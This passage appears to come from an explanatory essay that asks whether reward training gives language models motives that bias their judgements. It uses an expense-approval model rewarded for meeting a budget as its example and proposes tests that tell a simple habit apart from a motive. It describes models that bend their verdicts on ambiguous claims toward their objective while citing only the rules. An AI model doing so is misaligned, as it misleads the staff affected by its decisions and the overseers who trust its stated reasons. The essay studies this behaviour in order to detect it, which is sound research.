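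Selectivity is the most useful test, but it has the least evidence. The profit goal could influence the models only on ambiguous reports, because every model flags an obvious danger. But simple reweighting produces the same pattern without a motive. In the expense example, training raised approvals of doubtful dinners from 20 to 83 per cent. The same reward would raise approvals of clearly bad claims from 1 to only 17 per cent.

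Three of So's eight models hardly changed their judgements under a profit goal, but this isn't enough evidence either, because their developers may have trained them differently. The relevant comparison is within one model, between cases where a conclusion serves its objective and otherwise identical cases where it doesn't. Howe and Carroll's rewards didn't allow this comparison, because their model earned a point for recommending the immediate payoff in every case, so the habit and the motive always pointed to the same answer.

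Some independent evidence suggests that models have stable preferences. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on five models and more than 1,300 tasks. The models tended to choose the tasks they had rated as more motivating, put more effort into them, and perform better on them. A motive should affect choices and effort in this way. The research does not establish whether the pattern comes from human text or from later training, and a preference for one task over another does not necessarily bias reasoning about right and wrong.

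Nora's firm could run a better test by rewarding its expense model for finishing each month as close as possible to the budget. Approving a claim would then raise the model's reward when the department has money left and lower it when the department has overspent. The firm would tell the model to judge every claim by the rules alone, then show it Ruth's £12 lunch with a client once in each situation.

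A model with a simple habit of approving or refusing claims would give the same verdict on the lunch whether or not the department had money left. If the model judged the lunch to be within the rules when there was money left and outside them when there wasn't, and cited only the rules each time, the budget would be influencing its reasoning. But it might still have learned a more complicated habit of refusing claims whenever the department has overspent. The firm could test for this by telling the model something that never came up in training, for example that a refused claim now costs the department more than a paid one because staff can appeal. A model with the complicated habit would keep refusing the lunch, while one motivated to meet the budget would start approving it as a business meal.
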